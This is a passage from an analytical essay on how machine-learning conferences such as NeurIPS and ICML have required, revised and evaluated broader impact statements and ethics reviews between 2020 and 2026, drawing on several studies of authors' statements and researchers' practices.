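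The second lesson is to make expectations clear, because authors had interpreted the task in very different ways. Some described only benefits, perhaps because they were used to writing grant applications that ask for them. Some considered only harms that their paper newly introduced, or only effects within about six months. Others wrote about reproducibility, which is whether other researchers can obtain the same results. Some covered only the four points suggested in the NeurIPS template. Ashurst and colleagues recommend that organisers separate the parts of responsible research, such as reproducibility, the protection of human subjects and downstream impact, and say which of them a requirement is for.

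Their third lesson, more a recommendation than a finding, is the need for transparency and constructive deliberation. They infer from the variety of responses that researchers still disagreed about the purpose of impact statements, and they want the discussion to include experts on society and the people the research affects. All three lessons closely resemble the suggestions in the Perspective, which Ashurst had co-written before the evaluation appeared. The data support those suggestions, particularly the one about clear expectations, but did not change the team's view of the problem.

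Ashurst and colleagues are cautious about the requirement's value, saying that one year, with little guidance or warning, is too short a trial to judge its potential. They treat the 90% of authors who wrote something as evidence of reflection, which is generous, because an author can fill a paragraph without much thought. Even real reflection may not change the next project. The few researchers with flagged papers whom Nishi and colleagues interviewed described changing a publication and changing a research direction as separate matters.

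### Did the guide help?

In discussing their second lesson, Ashurst and colleagues write that outside guidance gave researchers "some additional help", citing the guide and Hecht's suggestions. Their data cannot support this, because the dataset does not record which authors had read the guide. Nobody compared the statements of authors who used it with those of authors who did not.

Ashurst was the first author of both the guide and the evaluation. The evaluation's acknowledgements thank three of the guide's other authors, Anderljung, Prunkl and Shevlane, for discussion and input, and GovAI lists the evaluation among its own research. These ties are a reason to want independent evidence on whether the guidance worked, though they give little reason to distrust the counts, which others can check and which often reflect poorly on the requirement.

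Comparing statements by authors who used the guide with statements by those who didn't would not reliably show whether it helped, because authors who looked for a guide were probably more interested in the subject to begin with. A conference could instead send the guide to a random half of its authors and ask readers to judge the statements without knowing who had received it. NeurIPS accepted nearly 2,000 papers in 2020, enough for such a test to detect even a fairly small improvement.

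## Have later conference rules followed the group's recommendations?

NeurIPS required the section for only one year. In March 2021 the new program chairs replaced it with a paper checklist, which asks about research practice, including societal impact. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they had read a survey of the 2020 authors, listened to the workshop on broader impacts, and consulted researchers inside and outside the NeurIPS community. They concluded that authors wanted "more guidance" on doing research responsibly and "more flexibility" in how they wrote about it.

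The chairs did not mention the Perspective. Ashurst had helped to organise the workshop, so some of the GovAI group's thinking may have reached them that way. But where a later rule matches one of the group's recommendations, the conference organisers may have had the same idea independently.

### From a section to a checklist

The 2021 NeurIPS *Checklist* included a narrower question than the 2020 rule: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors answered yes, no or "n/a", and could add a short justification. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritize societal impact when using the extra page, though authors with more experiments to report had a reason to use it for those instead.

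The chairs also built the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see the questions before the last minute. This helps a little with the timing problem, although most authors have already done much of the research by the time they start writing.

Far fewer papers discussed their impact under the new rule. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. In 2020, about 90% of authors had attempted one. The search probably missed few discussions, since the team read a dozen of the papers it hadn't flagged and found none. But NeurIPS had simultaneously dropped the requirement, changed the question and started counting the discussion toward the page limit, so the figures don't show which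 change mattered most.

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements that authors had written voluntarily. Even among these, only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 2% the authors had put one into practice. More than a third discussed benefits, which authors had not been asked about. Some authors shifted responsibility away from their own work. In one paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, the authors acknowledged that such methods raise problems of fairness and privacy but said their work added nothing new to these problems.

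Two of the statements show how much the answers could differ. A theoretical paper said only that its authors anticipated no negative impact, because the work was theoretical. A paper on a method intended for use with hospitals warned that an attack might expose private data, and listed technical settings that would reduce the risk.

NeurIPS has since reworded its question about impacts. According to Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), by 2023 it asked about negative impacts only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". By 2026 NeurIPS had dropped that condition and was asking about benefits again.

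### Guidance and transparency

The 2026 NeurIPS template includes a checklist on which authors must say whether their paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts" of the work. They must justify their answer in one or two sentences, whatever it is. NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that lacks the checklist, and it publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper. In 2021, authors could leave the checklist out of the final version of an accepted paper.

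The accompanying advice is more specific than anything in the 2020 FAQ. Authors should consider harms that arise when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it. NeurIPS also suggests remedies, such as restricting access to a model or monitoring how people use it. A separate question covers safeguards for data or models that carry a high risk of misuse.

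For foundational research, NeurIPS asks authors to point out a harmful application if there is a "direct path" to it. Someone who improves the quality of generative models could fairly mention that people might use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. But a researcher who devises a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it would help people train deepfake models faster. This rule is much clearer than the 2020 exemption for work with no particular application in view, and it spares authors some empty speculation. However, it still exempts the methods whose effects may spread furthest. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a paper by the family of methods likely to follow from it would cover some of these methods.

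The meaning of "N/A" has become stricter. In 2020 an author could write "not applicable" after failing to foresee an application. In 2026 "N/A" means "that there is no societal impact of the work performed", and authors who choose it should explain why. A theorist who can't tell what the effects will be should therefore answer "no" and give that as the reason. Some authors will probably miss the distinction, because the checklist's general instructions define "N/A" more loosely, as "not applicable" or "not available".

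Prunkl and colleagues wanted organisers to explain the purpose of a requirement. NeurIPS does this in its 2026 handbook, stating that the checklist is meant to help authors reflect on responsible research. The handbook also includes a code of ethics that lists areas of concern, including safety, surveillance, deception and the environment. These largely meet the request for clear expectations. However, the checklist offers only brief examples of harms rather than the model statements that authors in 2020 had most wanted.

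NeurIPS has adopted only part of the group's proposal for a pool of ethics experts. NeurIPS (2026) asked for volunteer ethics reviewers in its May newsletter, and the handbook describes them as a resource for reviewers who are unsure about a paper. Prunkl and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to consult the experts, but at NeurIPS, authors hear from an ethics reviewer only after they have submitted a paper and someone has flagged it.

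### What can a poor answer cost?

NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" or "N/A" is not generally grounds for rejection. It also tells reviewers to reward rather than punish authors for being open about negative impact. This instruction directly addresses the worry that candour could hurt a paper, though reviewers may not follow it.

A poor answer can still count against a paper. Reviewers are to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation and to say on the review form whether the authors have adequately addressed the implications of their work. The top two of the six overall scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and a paper with unaddressed ones can receive the lowest score.

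One of the handbook's examples of a clear ethical concern is a failure to discuss the "dual-use implications" of a method, meaning its potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. A reviewer should raise such an omission with the area chair without waiting for an ethics review. The paper may then need revision or face rejection, as with "other kinds of potentially-addressable imperfections". This comes close to the Perspective's suggestion that conferences could reject papers over unsatisfactory statements. This guidance is also hard to reconcile with the reassurance about "no" and "N/A", and an author who reads only the checklist would not learn of it.

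If reviewers are unsure, they can flag the paper for an ethics review instead. The ethics reviewers comment, the authors may reply, and the ordinary reviewers and area chair take the exchange into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can, regardless of its scientific quality.

The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines list quality, clarity, significance and originality as the main criteria for scoring papers, but not potential harm. If a paper addresses a real-world need, reviewers may count its potential benefit towards significance, but the guidelines do not provide for lowering that score because of potential harm. In 2018, Hecht and colleagues criticized the same imbalance in how researchers describe their work.

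### ICML's stock sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest conferences, has kept closer to the 2020 model. Its 2026 call for papers requires a broader impact statement in a separate section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. The call links to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 with tips on writing one.

But ICML also provides a standard two-sentence statement that authors may use when the ethical implications of their work are those already well established in advancing machine learning. It states that the paper aims to advance the field and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML expects this statement to be enough "in many cases".

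Prunkl and colleagues had warned that very prescriptive guidance might produce boilerplate, and the ICML organisers supplied boilerplate for authors to use. This saves theorists from writing a paragraph nobody needs, and readers can see that the authors chose not to discuss consequences. The NeurIPS rule seems better on this point because authors who decline must give a reason. Authors who use the ICML wording acknowledge that their work has many consequences without explaining why they leave them out.

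ICML gives authors some incentive to write more by reminding them that ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper. On its *Research Ethics* page, ICML also asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data. Those who use datasets containing copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. As at NeurIPS, authors who present general-purpose methods need not cover speculative uses comprehensively.

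ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for research on language technology, combines the two approaches. Authors fill in a checklist based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one and are also expected to discuss societal impact in the paper.

### Do better tools help?

Clearer questions will not help authors who misunderstand what downstream impact means. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. All but two confused downstream impact with research integrity or the welfare of human subjects. When asked how the team had assessed its effects on society, one described protecting study participants' privacy.

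Many of the 25 believed that their research affected society only through their company's products, so some left the harms to the product teams, who decided how to use the research and did not always tell the researchers. Others were afraid to speak up. A junior researcher working on face-swapping had thought about how users under 18 might misuse it, but did not tell an enthusiastic manager for fear of being a "buzz killer". Sixteen of the researchers said they began to think about a conference's impact statement only when the deadline was close. For some work, even an early statement in a paper would come too late. One researcher published the limitations of a set of AI models after a product team had already built the models into new features.

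Deng and colleagues used these interviews to design an assessment template with the same 25 researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. The seventh and final version has 16 questions. They begin with a plain description of the project, then cover its intended uses, the people it might affect and the ways it might harm them, and end with a plan for reducing the harm. Researchers also judge how likely and how severe each harm is, and who could prevent it. They may answer the questions about impact in any order and are encouraged to return to them as the project develops. The template gives researchers much more help than a conference checklist does, and they can start using it before the research is finished.

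Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the template for a week on their current projects, spending an average of 81 minutes on it. Fourteen thought it could help them draft an impact statement for a paper, and 12 said it had persuaded them, or persuaded them further, that they should consider the harm their work might do. One intern had assumed that a technology to assist blind people could have no negative impact, then thought of several unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

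Yet eight of the 15 interns did not agree that they would use the template again. Many found it too long, and one who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, found that most of the questions on impact did not apply. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group, and they did not analyse the content of the answers because the projects were unpublished. The trial therefore shows that interns found the template useful, but not that it improved their forecasts. The team thought conference guidance was still not effective enough, even though Wortman Vaughan, one of its members, had been one of the chairs who introduced the NeurIPS checklist.

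Who reads an assessment may matter as much as the questions researchers answer in it. One of the experts interviewed reported a "drastic improvement" in the quality of assessments once researchers knew that their managers and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's account of one organisation, but it fits the Perspective's emphasis on incentives.

Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, are more hostile to the checklist. They call it "long and tedious" and argue that checklists like it lead researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy. They want NeurIPS to reconsider it and audio research conferences to require a separate page. Their objection that the checklist does not reach a paper's readers is weaker now that NeurIPS publishes it, although few readers may look beyond the references. They did not examine any checklist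 answers, so their claim about bureaucracy is a judgement rather than a finding.

They did examine ethics statements in music research. At the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, where authors could add an extra page on ethics, 37 of 133 papers (28%) did so. A similar share of NeurIPS papers discussed impact in 2021, when doing so was also voluntary. Six of the 37 mentioned only that a review board had approved the project. At a conference on new musical interfaces that required a statement, 49 of the 50 AI papers had one. The requirement evidently got authors to write a statement, and the wording of the request largely determined its content. The organisers had asked about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most authors wrote about little else.

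These results support separating ethical questions that authors tend to treat as one. In 2022 Ashurst, Solon Barocas, Rosie Campbell and Deborah Raji published *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, on matching different ethical problems to different mechanisms. The NeurIPS checklist now separates some of these problems, with one question each on broader impacts, safeguards and the protection of human subjects.

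### Has the community kept deliberating?

Prunkl and colleagues wanted continuing public discussion of whether a requirement was working. In 2022 Madhulika Srikumar, Ashurst and other researchers made a related call in *Advancing Ethics Review Practices in AI Research* for a coordinated effort to try different forms of ethics review and study their effects.

NeurIPS has made this kind of study easier by publishing reviews. About 265 papers received ethics reviews in 2021, compared with thirteen in 2020. Liu and colleagues could read 96 reviews of 50 of the 2021 papers, but the reviews of another 215, which were rejected, remained private. About 70% of the reviews they read raised questions beyond policy compliance, such as whether a voice conversion system might help racists harass people.

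Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, often further discussion, and 6% recommended removing something. About a quarter recommended steps to reduce harm. Authors who replied were generally willing to accept at least some of the advice. One team agreed to replace a questionable dataset that it had used only because an earlier paper had, which shows that an ethics reviewer can get authors to reconsider a choice they made by default. But most of the public reviews are of papers that NeurIPS accepted, and authors may not have made the changes they promised in their replies. Someone had to verify the changes first only when acceptance was conditional, which was rare.

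From 2026, ICML goes further by publishing the submitted version of every accepted paper alongside the final one, so anyone can see whether authors rewrote their impact statement during review. It would also be easy to count how many authors used the stock answer, because its wording is fixed.

Neither conference has tested whether its rule improves what authors write. NeurIPS could, since its chairs run randomised experiments on the review process, but the one planned for 2026 is about reviewers' use of language models.
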